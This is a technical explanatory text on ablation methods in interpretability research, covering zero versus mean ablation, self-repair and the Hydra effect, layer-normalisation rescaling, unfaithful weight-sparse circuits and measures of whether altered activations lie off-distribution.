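Zero and mean ablation differ most for a unit whose activation has a very large mean and varies little. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a handful of activations that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others and take nearly the same value whatever the input. Setting just these few activations to zero made the model's performance collapse, while setting them to their means hardly changed it.

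The unit's value is almost always very close to its mean, so mean ablation shows that the network gets almost no information about the current input from it. Zero ablation shows that the network depends on the unit's constant value. The two results seem contradictory only if both are supposed to measure the unit's "importance". The attention head in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to drive a feature under zero ablation but not under mean ablation may be a milder example of the same difference.

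Oskin found something similar in one of five successful training runs of the same model. Four attention channels in an early layer had outputs between 115 and 143 in size at every position, with a spread of only 0.002. Zeroing one of them would change its output by more than 100, while mean ablation would change it by a few thousandths. Even without ablation, the channels distorted the calculation of which parts of the model mattered. They added a large constant to every token's score, so one or two parts seemed to account for a whole prediction. Once Oskin subtracted each part's average output, the number of parts rose to 94.

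### Reading a paper that reports one method

How much the method matters depends on whether the experiment removed the parts in question or kept only those parts. If it removed a few and the answer changed, a different replacement value will often lead to the same conclusion, unless the parts have a large constant output. If it kept only a circuit, a single method is not enough. A high score with zeros outside the circuit is especially doubtful, and the paper should also give the scores for keeping nothing and for keeping a random set of parts the same size as the circuit, using the same replacement.

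With mean ablation, the choice of examples to average over matters as much as the choice to use a mean. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) looked for circuits in a small transformer that carries out ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying or reversing them. It replaced everything outside a circuit with its average over examples of that circuit's operation. Each circuit for an operation on a single string scored above 0.94 on its own operation, where 1 means output probabilities identical to the full model's. But every input names the operation, so the averages may preserve the information that the task is, say, reversal. If so, a circuit can score well without the parts of the model that read the instruction. The paper reports results for zero ablation, which would delete that information, in an appendix.

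The raw logit can also be misleading, because layer normalisation can make all the logits rise together when components are removed. Oskin therefore measures the difference between the predicted token's logit and that of its closest competitor. This rarely changed the conclusion on the main model, but on some other models the two measures gave opposite results up to 45% of the time on whether a removal had helped or hurt the prediction.

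A paper should also show how many prompts it used and how the result varies between them. In another of Oskin's experiments, on 28 predictions, a circuit built by tracing which parts feed into others preserved 54% of the predictions, while an equally large set of the parts with the biggest direct contributions preserved 32%. On 150 predictions, the tracing method preserved 60% and the simpler set 65%.

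If there is time for only one more run, the most useful second method is one that would fail for a different reason. A circuit may score well under zero ablation because zeroing removed contributions that opposed it, and a rerun with mean or resampled activations restores some of those contributions. If a circuit fails under resampling, information about the donor input may have overwhelmed it, and a rerun with means removes most of that information. Repeating a zero ablation with means is much less informative if the units' mean activations are close to zero.

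## How the rest of the model responds to an ablation

When an experimenter ablates one component, the later components still run, but on an altered residual stream, so some of their outputs change. The measured effect therefore combines the direct effect of the ablation with the effects of these later changes, which can cancel much of the direct effect.

### Direct effect and total effect

A component can raise the correct token's logit by writing towards that token in the residual stream, which carries the contribution straight to the output, or by writing something that later components use. The direct effect includes only the first route, and experimenters measure it by changing the component's output while holding every later component's output at its normal value. An ordinary ablation lets the later components respond, so it measures the total effect.

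Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct effect)

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it removes that 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer of Chinchilla 7B had a smaller total effect than direct effect for most layers and prompts. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation should also damage whatever later layers build on the missing output. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token, they ablated each attention layer and MLP block one at a time, using activations from 15 other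 prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top prediction. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the prediction than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They call this compensation the Hydra effect.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in how much the later layers compensated.

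Rushing and Nanda asked whether this also happens with smaller ablations and ordinary text. They resampled single heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of The Pile, a large training dataset for language models. Each head matters on few tokens, so they looked at the 2% where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and erratic. Later components might restore almost none of a head's direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction.

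### Backup and reduced opposition

Later components can compensate in two ways, which have different meanings for the experimenter. In the first, a component that was doing little starts to do the ablated component's job. In the second, a component that was working against the ablated one stops doing so. *The Hydra Effect* calls this opposition erasure. Suppose a head P adds 1.0 to the right token's logit:

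| Type of compensation | Later component's contribution, normal run | Later component's contribution, P ablated | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| backup | 0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| reduced opposition | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

Ablating P gives −0.3 in both cases. With a backup, the intact network gets the full 1.0 from P, so the ablation understates P's role in normal use. With reduced opposition, the later component in the intact network subtracts 0.7 in response to P's output, so P adds only 0.3 on balance. In this case the ablation measures P's role correctly and the direct effect overstates it. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter has to check what the later component contributes in the normal run.

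Both occur in real models. In Chinchilla 7B, much of the response to early ablations came from other attention layers, but for ablations at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP blocks, which lowered the top token's logit less than they had before. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the MLP response to a few neurons. For one late head in Llama 7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP block made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

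The neurons that compensate for an ablated head vary with the prompt. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active in the repair on more than 16% of tokens. An experimenter therefore can't expect to disable the compensation by removing one fixed set of neurons.

### What a small effect means

The direct effect helps to tell an unused head from one whose removal the network compensated for. If the head writes strongly towards the right token but ablating it changes little, a later component has compensated. The next step is to find the components whose contributions changed and ablate them together with the head. For example, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads, which start copying the name in IOI sentences when the usual name movers are knocked out.

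A head with a small direct effect may still affect the output through later layers. In Chinchilla 7B, the early layers had almost no direct effect but large total effects, because their contribution passes through later layers. An early component could also have a backup that a direct-effect measure would miss. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their study.

They consider the problem serious but manageable for finding circuits. A circuit search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so losing a fraction of the measured effect rarely changes which components the search selects. But the fraction varies between components, so a search can misjudge borderline ones, and it will miss any component whose ablation the rest of the network fully compensates for.

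### Normal computation or a response to damage?

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small developed backup components because it was trained with dropout. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still compensated for ablations, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. But networks never lose a layer in normal use, so it is unclear why training would produce this ability. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, which would favor networks that can compensate for the loss, but they did not test this.

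Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, iterative inference, in which each layer reduces the error remaining in the prediction held in the residual stream. For example, several heads might be able to copy a name. The earliest would copy it and write a signal that stops later heads from copying it again. If an ablation removes the earliest head, that signal is missing, so a later head copies the name. On this view, the later head computes the same function as before on a different input.

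Some of the evidence fits. The backup name mover heads sometimes copy names on general text, without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of one head in GPT-2 medium to that head's own input, the head contributed less than before. But they informally observed no sign of self-repair for some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token.

More recently, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for compensation in unaltered runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to undo part of the previous layer's contribution, with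 an average similarity of about −0.2. By comparison, two vectors pointing in random directions in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size before the next layer read it. The more they amplified it, the more the next layer's output opposed it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed it completely, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, mainly in the early layers. They caution that the extreme settings produce states that never occur in normal use, and that the effect seen after complete removal may have a different cause.

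This is good evidence that opposition between layers is part of normal computation, at least in those five families. But this opposition can't account for all self-repair. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern. In the other models, the pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while Rushing and Nanda found self-repair mostly in later ones.

### Rescaling by layer normalisation

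Some self-repair comes from the final layer normalisation, without any head or neuron responding to the ablation. Before a transformer computes its logits, this step divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. An ablation that shortens the vector makes this number smaller, so whatever remains in the vector has a larger effect on the logits.

Ablation usually does shorten the vector. When a head strongly supports the right token, other components probably support it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the sum. Removing that output shortens the sum, and replacing it with an unrelated activation is unlikely to restore the lost length.

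Consider a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation. Let S be the divisor in the normal run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. The ablation first changes the right token's logit by the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, and the new divisor then rescales the whole result:

new logit = (S / S′) · (old logit + ΔDE)

Suppose the old logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, all of which the ablation removes.

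| S / S′ | New logit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no rescaling) | 9.50 | −0.50 |
| 1.02 | 9.69 | −0.31 |
| 1.05 | 9.98 | −0.02 |
| 1.06 | 10.07 | +0.07 |

When a head supplies 0.5 of the correct answer's logit of 10, a 2% decrease in the normalization divisor after ablation offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect, because the divisor applies to the whole logit. With a 6% decrease, the answer's logit rises even though the ablated head supported that answer.

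Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting it. Pythia-160M runs each attention layer in parallel with the MLP block, so no component comes after these heads, and the rescaling was the only possible source of repair.

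They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across models. They treat this figure as a rough indication because the repaired fraction often takes extreme values, and they had to clip it to between 0 and 100% on each token before averaging.

The logit difference has this problem too, because the rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, and so multiplies the gap between any two. Accuracy is safer, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest.

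The experimenter can remove the effect by freezing the final scale, which means saving S from the normal run and dividing by it in the altered run. In the example, the logit then falls by the full 0.5. Other kinds of self-repair remain, since later heads and neurons still respond to the altered residual stream.

The experimenter can also freeze the normalisation scales inside the network, but this can give components inputs they never receive in normal use. Normalisation gives each component a vector of standard length, but dividing a shortened vector by a saved scale leaves it too short. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the scales or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length most.

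### When almost everything is ablated

Rescaling matters most in tests of whether a circuit is sufficient, because these tests ablate nearly the whole network. Suppose the full network's final residual stream has a length of 50 and a component of 10 towards the right answer. A circuit that produces a vector of length 5, with a component of 1 towards the right answer, gives the same logit after normalisation. It would pass the test although it supplies only a tenth of the full network's component towards the right answer.

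The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues are a good test case because their circuits are small enough to read in full. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. To find a circuit that reaches a target loss, a search learns an on-or-off switch for each node, penalizes each node left on, and fixes the others at their mean activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same pretraining loss.

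Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating only the circuit, and performance dropped severely. They acknowledge that mean ablation is a weaker test than the resampling in causal scrubbing, which their early circuits had much more trouble passing. They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural state should harm performance much more often than it helps, so the error should make circuits look too large rather than too small.

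That defence is reasonable when someone chooses the ablations without regard to their effect on the loss. But the search tries many combinations and keeps those with a low loss, so if a few unnatural states happen to produce the right answer, it will tend to find them.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found evidence that this happens. Drori trained small two-layer models on simple stories and ran nearly the same search, but with zero ablation. One task was to choose the pronoun in sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave these answers with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version needed about 10 nodes. The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the search must have built the behaviour out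 of parts that serve other purposes.

Circuits for the sensible tasks also differed from the model they came from. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, this head spread its attention evenly over all the words, but it still worked because the remaining value channels responded only to names. Some nodes changed roles. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

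A third task was a simplified IOI, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right pronoun matches the gender of the first name, but the two names had opposite genders in all the sentences in Drori's search. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. One model chose the right pronoun on 89% of such sentences and on 81% of new sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it was mostly following the first name.

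Drori ran the search on this model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences, as expected if they follow the second-name rule. These circuits match the model's answers on the sentences used to find them, but they compute something different from the model.

Drori also found that the residual stream before the final layer normalisation was shorter in the pruned models, as in the example of lengths 50 and 5. When Drori froze the normalisation scales at their values from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The resulting circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in a smaller one, so freezing the scales removes one way for a circuit to pass unfairly but not all of them.

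### Zero or mean outside a weight-sparse circuit

Drori had switched from the mean to zero because zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. In hindsight, Drori thinks the mean may have given more faithful circuits, although they would have needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. One commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite in other experiments. Drori's models had two layers and learned from stories, while Gao and colleagues mostly used eight layers and Python code, but neither study shows whether this explains the difference. Smaller circuits are poor evidence for a replacement value, because zeros outside a circuit can make it look better than it is, as they did in Oskin's experiments. A search that rewards small size will favor circuits that benefit from this.

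Drori's main tests all used zero ablation, so they show that this kind of search can produce unfaithful circuits, but not how often Gao and colleagues' circuits are unfaithful. There is better evidence that one of those circuits, which closes nested lists, is faithful. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists. A circuit that the model doesn't use would be unlikely to predict a new failure so precisely.

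Another commenter asked whether the nonsense result was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well. The commenter argued that anyone who searches enough random pieces of metal will find a usable screw, and that this doesn't prove the shape of a real screw gives no information about its purpose. Drori replied that lottery tickets are subnetworks that still need training. In the earlier results that prompted the study, networks with random weights did well on image tasks after masking alone.

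As the screw analogy shows, the model may still use a circuit found by search, but the search can't establish whether it does. Drori draws no conclusion against weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later tested models from both studies and reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights have a readable meaning, far more than in a dense model. This result concerns the full model's weights, so it doesn't show that the pruned circuits are faithful.

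### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

A commenter who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts, reported similar problems and suggested a different test. If a search can ablate many nodes completely, it can choose a set whose effects cancel. Suppose a circuit gives a logit difference of 4, and two parts outside it, A and B, contribute +5 and −5:

| Parts outside the circuit | Logit difference |
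|---|---|
| both intact | 4 |
| both ablated | 4 |
| only A ablated | −1 |
| only B ablated | 9 |

The usual test compares only the first two rows, which would lead us to conclude that neither A nor B matters. Both would fail the stricter test for being unimportant in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which also covers ablating either of them alone or in part.

That method applies the test with random amounts of ablation. During training, a small network estimates each part's importance on the current input as a number g between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A part with g = 1 stays intact, and one with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount. A second penalty keeps the values of g low, because otherwise setting every g to 1 would avoid the first penalty.

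Ablating A and B by random amounts would usually expose them, since it shifts the logit difference by about 1.7 on average. But it makes the answer wrong on only 2% of draws, because A must be almost gone while B is almost intact. With hundreds of parts, random draws could easily miss the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) therefore add adversarial ablation to the training, where an optimiser searches for the pattern of ablations outside the chosen parts that harms the output most. They use it to decompose a small language model, including its attention layers.

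The commenter proposed the same test for circuits. The experimenter chooses the nodes to keep, and the optimiser chooses which of the others to ablate. According to the comment, this makes freezing the normalisation scales unnecessary. A circuit that passes only because the residual stream has shrunk would fail whenever the optimiser leaves enough of the other nodes running.

The adversary can also break a faithful circuit. Suppose the circuit gives a logit difference of 4, and 1,000 unimportant nodes each add or subtract 0.01, with the sign varying at random from prompt to prompt. Ablating all of them changes the logit difference by about 0.3 on a typical prompt. If the optimiser could choose separately for each prompt, it would ablate only the 500 or so nodes that raise the logit difference, which lowers it by 5 and makes the answer wrong. The commenter's group therefore makes the optimiser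 choose one ablation pattern for a whole batch of prompts. Because each node's sign varies across the batch, a fixed pattern gains little from the noise.

The comment gives no results for Drori's circuits, so it is unclear how well the adversarial test separates faithful circuits from unfaithful ones. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict, and the adversarial test is also too strict if the adversary has too much freedom. Researchers could calibrate the test by running it on networks with known circuits, such as the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues used, and limiting the adversary until the correct circuit passes.

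## Measuring whether the altered activations occur in normal use

Ablation can put a network into a state that it doesn't reach on normal inputs, but "off-distribution" covers at least three different situations. The toy network that chooses between Mary and John can illustrate them. In normal use, its activations are a = 6 and c = 2 on Mary sentences, and a = 4 and c = −2 on John sentences. An experimenter could create any of these states on a John sentence:

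| State | What is unusual about it |
|---|---|
| a = 0, c = −2 | a is outside its usual range |
| a = 6, c = −2 | both values are usual, but they never occur together |
| a = 6, c = 2 | the whole state is usual, but only on Mary sentences |

Zero ablation can push a unit outside its normal range. Resampling one component keeps each value normal but can create unusual combinations of values. The last row covers the case where the experimenter replaces everything that the later layers read. The network's activations are then normal, but it gives the answer it would give on the donor sentence, which is wrong for the current sentence.

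The simplest check is whether each unit stays within its normal range. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, define a neuron's range as the 0.1st to 99.9th percentile of its values on normal prompts. Each neuron is therefore out of range on 0.2% of normal inputs. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so about six will be out of range on an average normal input. Finding six in an altered run is no cause for concern, but finding 600 would be. The check misses gaps inside the range. For example, a = 5, the value that mean ablation writes in, would pass even though a never takes that value in normal use.

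### The region of normal states

To check whether a combination of activations is normal, the experimenter needs a description of the normal ones. Each state can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and normal inputs produce a cloud of points. Researchers call the region this cloud occupies the manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, but here the word usually has a looser meaning. The neuroscientists Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, use it for whatever part of the space the observed activity patterns occupy, and do not assume that this part is smooth or connected.

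*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate region of activations for each class of input. If an intervention is meant to turn a John sentence into a Mary sentence, the altered activations count as divergent if they fall outside the Mary region. This definition suits interventions that swap one concept for another, but it is harder to apply to an ablation that should only delete the name, because neither region is the obvious target.

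Experimenters can observe only a sample of the activations that occur in normal use. The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, but a sample of 2,000 activations lies in a flat slice of at most 1,999 dimensions. Almost every new activation from a normal input will lie outside that slice, so a strict test of membership in the sampled region would reject nearly all normal activations. Practical measures therefore give a distance, which means little until the experimenter computes the same distance for new normal activations.

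Distances in thousands of dimensions can also be misleading. If each of 4,096 coordinates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, two random points are typically about 90 apart, and a new point is about 87 from the nearest of 2,000 sampled points. The mean is only about 62 from its nearest sampled point, so by this measure it seems more typical than a new point from the same distribution, even though almost no points lie near the mean. The effect is weaker for real activations because they vary mostly along far fewer directions.

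### Four measures of distance

Let x_1, x_2 and so on be the sampled normal activations, and v an altered one. Three of the common measures apply to a single altered activation:

nearest-neighbour distance = min over i of |v − x_i|

Mahalanobis distance = √( (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) )

local-PCA residual = |(I − P)(v − x_n)|

The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the altered activation v to the closest sampled activation. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far v is from the mean μ, using the covariance matrix Σ to give more weight to directions in which normal activations vary little. For a single unit, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

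The local-PCA residual assumes the region is roughly flat at small scales. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The experimenter finds the sampled activation x_n nearest to v, runs PCA on the neighbours of x_n, and keeps the directions that account for 95% of the variation among them. P projects onto those directions, so the formula gives the length of the part of v − x_n that points out of the region.

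Suppose a layer has two units, and its normal states all lie on a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). The sample is the twelve points on this circle with whole-number coordinates, such as (5, 0), (4, 3) and (3, 4). The table compares three other states, using the exact tangent to the circle in place of the directions that PCA would estimate.

| State | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Local-PCA residual |
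|---|---|---|---|
| (4.74, 1.58), a normal state missing from the sample | 1.60 | 1.41 | 0.26 |
| (0, 0), the mean | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| (5, 5), the first unit from (5, 0) and the second from (0, 5) | 2.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The Mahalanobis distance of the mean is zero by definition, so a mean ablation would always appear perfectly normal by this measure, even when the mean lies in a hole in the distribution. The nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual are both largest for the mean here. The nearest-neighbour distance is too large for the normal state, because the sample has a gap there, while the local-PCA residual interpolates across the gap.

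Applying these measures to real networks requires further choices. The covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer samples than dimensions, so Liu and Chen compute the Mahalanobis distance along the 200 directions of greatest variation and add a term for whatever lies outside them. They use 30 neighbours for the local-PCA residual. Other settings could give different distances.

The fourth measure, earth mover's distance, compares a whole set of altered activations with an equally large set of normal ones. It matches each altered activation with a normal one so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible:

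EMD = min over matchings π of (1/N) · Σ |x_i − v_π(i)|

If the normal states are (5, 0) and (0, 5), swapping only their first units produces (0, 0) and (5, 5). Each altered state is 5 away from both normal states, so the earth mover's distance (EMD) is 5. Swapping the entire states leaves the set unchanged, so the EMD is 0, although each state now belongs to the wrong input. To detect this mismatch, the experimenter has to compare the states on each kind of input separately.

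### Why swapping units leaves the normal region

Grant and colleagues proved that swapping single coordinates between normal activations will sometimes produce an abnormal one, for almost any shape of region. In their simplest case, the region is a disc of radius r. One normal state lies on its edge at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

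√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r, so it lies outside the disc. Both coordinates of the new state are within their usual ranges. If the two states are drawn evenly from the whole disc rather than from its edge, about 9.5% of swaps land outside. In a narrow diagonal strip, where the two units rise and fall together, most would.

The general theorem covers any number of units. Suppose no swap leaves the region. If we start with any normal state and replace its coordinates one at a time with usual values from other normal states, every intermediate state will also be normal, so the region must contain every combination of usual values. If the region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two normal states stays inside it, it must be a box with its sides along the axes. Any other convex region, such as a ball, contains at least one pair of states for which some swap fails.

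The theorem shows only that such pairs exist. They may be rare, and the resulting states may be close to normal. For example, if a region differed from a box only slightly at one corner, nearly every swap would be harmless.

### How three common methods compare

Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three methods cause in language models. The first was mean-difference patching, the kind of shift that Marks and Tegmark used for truth. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a task that requires tracking which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and four token positions. They also replaced 2,000 activations from layer 25 of that model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

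The third method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new coordinates for an activation so that a few of them represent one concept, then swaps only those coordinates between inputs. Grant and colleagues compared 1,000 altered activations from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model with 1,000 normal ones.

In all three cases, the earth mover's distance between altered and normal activations was greater than the baseline distance between two sets of normal activations. The baseline is needed because two finite samples from the same region never match exactly. Grant and colleagues stress that the divergence doesn't by itself invalidate these methods or the claims that rest on them. It is least surprising for the autoencoder, because a reconstruction always leaves out some of the activation. The three distances are a poor basis for ranking the methods, since they come from different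 tasks, layers and sample sizes.

A method can succeed at changing behaviour while its altered activations lie well away from the normal ones, so its success rate is not enough to show whether those activations are normal. Grant and colleagues trained two versions of DAS on a small artificial network, one optimising only the network's answers and the other only how closely the altered activations matched normal ones with the intended values. The swaps produced the intended answer 99.7% of the time in the first version and 99.9% in the second, but the earth mover's distance between altered and normal activations along the relevant coordinates was 0.032 in the first and 0.007 in the second.

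### Gaussian noise and swapped words

An experimenter can corrupt the input and let the network compute the activations, instead of replacing an activation directly. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to do this. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important words, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. The other swaps the words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", so the corrupted prompt is still ordinary text.

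On facts like these, they corrupted the subject in GPT-2 XL, either by adding noise or by swapping in another subject, and then restored groups of five neighbouring MLP layers. With noise, the restored layers showed a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves the fact there. With swapped subjects, the peak was barely visible. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. But noise doesn't always exaggerate the effect, since swapping gave the more concentrated result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

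Zhang and Nanda then looked for signs of abnormal computation in GPT-2 small on IOI. On 500 normal sentences, the name mover heads gave the right name an average of 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise to the second mention instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to the right name and 21% to the first mention of the repeated name.

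An even split isn't strong evidence of damage, because we would also expect it if the heads had only lost the information about which name is repeated. The next test gives stronger evidence. Another group of heads, called S-inhibition heads, normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda restored the normal values these heads supply and measured the recovery on a scale from 0 (the spoiled run) to 1 (the normal run). Recovery was 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise had apparently disturbed something else that the name movers rely on.

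They also found that noise made an early head that helps with IOI appear to harm the model's performance. They describe all this evidence as tentative, and recommend swapping words whenever possible and using noise only when no suitable words exist or the replacements don't line up. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters and are now old.

### Equal distances can have unequal effects

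Two altered activations can be equally far from the original and affect the output very differently. In 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoder reconstructions and compared their effects with those of random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than the random vectors did in the residual stream, where the KL divergence was about 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. For autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

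A random error spreads over all the dimensions, so little of it falls in any particular few. In a 768-dimensional space, a random error of length 10 has a length of only about 1.6 within any given set of 20 directions. If later layers use those directions most, an error concentrated there would do far more damage than a random one of the same length.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later found further evidence that the errors aren't random. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. The paper suggests that the autoencoder may introduce some of the remainder. These findings strengthen the case for keeping the error term in the activation when ablating a feature.

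The same point applies to ablating a feature. If a feature's value is 5, setting it to 0 and setting it to 10 move the activation the same distance in opposite directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* reports that Lindsey found in 2024 that ablating a feature hurt the model's performance significantly more than doubling it. Reducing the feature's value had almost as strong an effect as removing it.

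### Flat regions and their edges

Some changes to an activation have almost no effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and measured how much the output changed. The output barely changed within certain regions and changed sharply at their edges. A path between two prompts typically crossed one edge, although hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the way.

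Networks with random weights didn't have these regions. The regions appeared during training, and their edges sharpened as training went on and were sharper in larger models. Prompts with different meanings tended to fall in different regions, so the regions may help the network ignore small errors.

To study this kind of error correction, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates an activation x towards a chosen direction without changing its length:

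x′ = |x| · (cos θ · u + sin θ · w)

Here u is the unit vector along x, w is the unit vector at right angles to it in the plane of the rotation, and θ is the angle of rotation. Keeping the activation's length fixed separates the effect of changing its direction from the effect of changing its length. The study alters layer 2 by default and measures the response at the second-to-last layer, because earlier work had found that the flat stretches are more pronounced when there are more layers between the two.

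Flat regions make a small effect harder to interpret. Replacing an activation with another in the same region may leave the output unchanged, even though the network would respond to a larger change in the same direction. A small change can also have a large effect if the activation starts near the edge of a region. Distance from normal activations is therefore an unreliable guide to how much an ablation disrupts the network. Liu and Chen also found that it poorly predicts whether a successful intervention works through the network's usual mechanism.

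### Why large replacements give conflicting answers

The distance between the old activation and its replacement also matters when both are perfectly normal. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared two ways of measuring a component's effect. One patches its activation from the spoiled prompt into a normal run, and the other patches its normal activation into a spoiled run. They measure different things, and are guaranteed to agree only if the component's effect doesn't depend on the state of the rest of the network. Let Y be the score, such as the logit difference, M the component's activation and B everything that reaches the later layers by other routes. The interaction is the difference between the two measured effects:

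interaction = [Y(M, B) − Y(M′, B)] − [Y(M, B′) − Y(M′, B′)]

where M and B are the values on the normal prompt, and M′ and B′ the values on the spoiled one. For example, if the network multiplies M by B, with M = 2 and B = 3 on the normal prompt and M′ = B′ = 1 on the spoiled one, the ablation lowers the score from 6 to 3. Restoring the component raises it from 1 to 2. The first experiment gives an effect of 3 and the second an effect of 1, so the interaction is 2.

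If the later layers simply added M and B, the interaction would be zero at any distance. Otherwise, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it has an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ |M − M′| · |B − B′| · (greatest curvature)

The curvature measures how much the network's response bends in the area between the four states. With B and B′ fixed, a larger change to the component allows a larger interaction. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the replacement activation for each of six IOI heads from its normal to its spoiled value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

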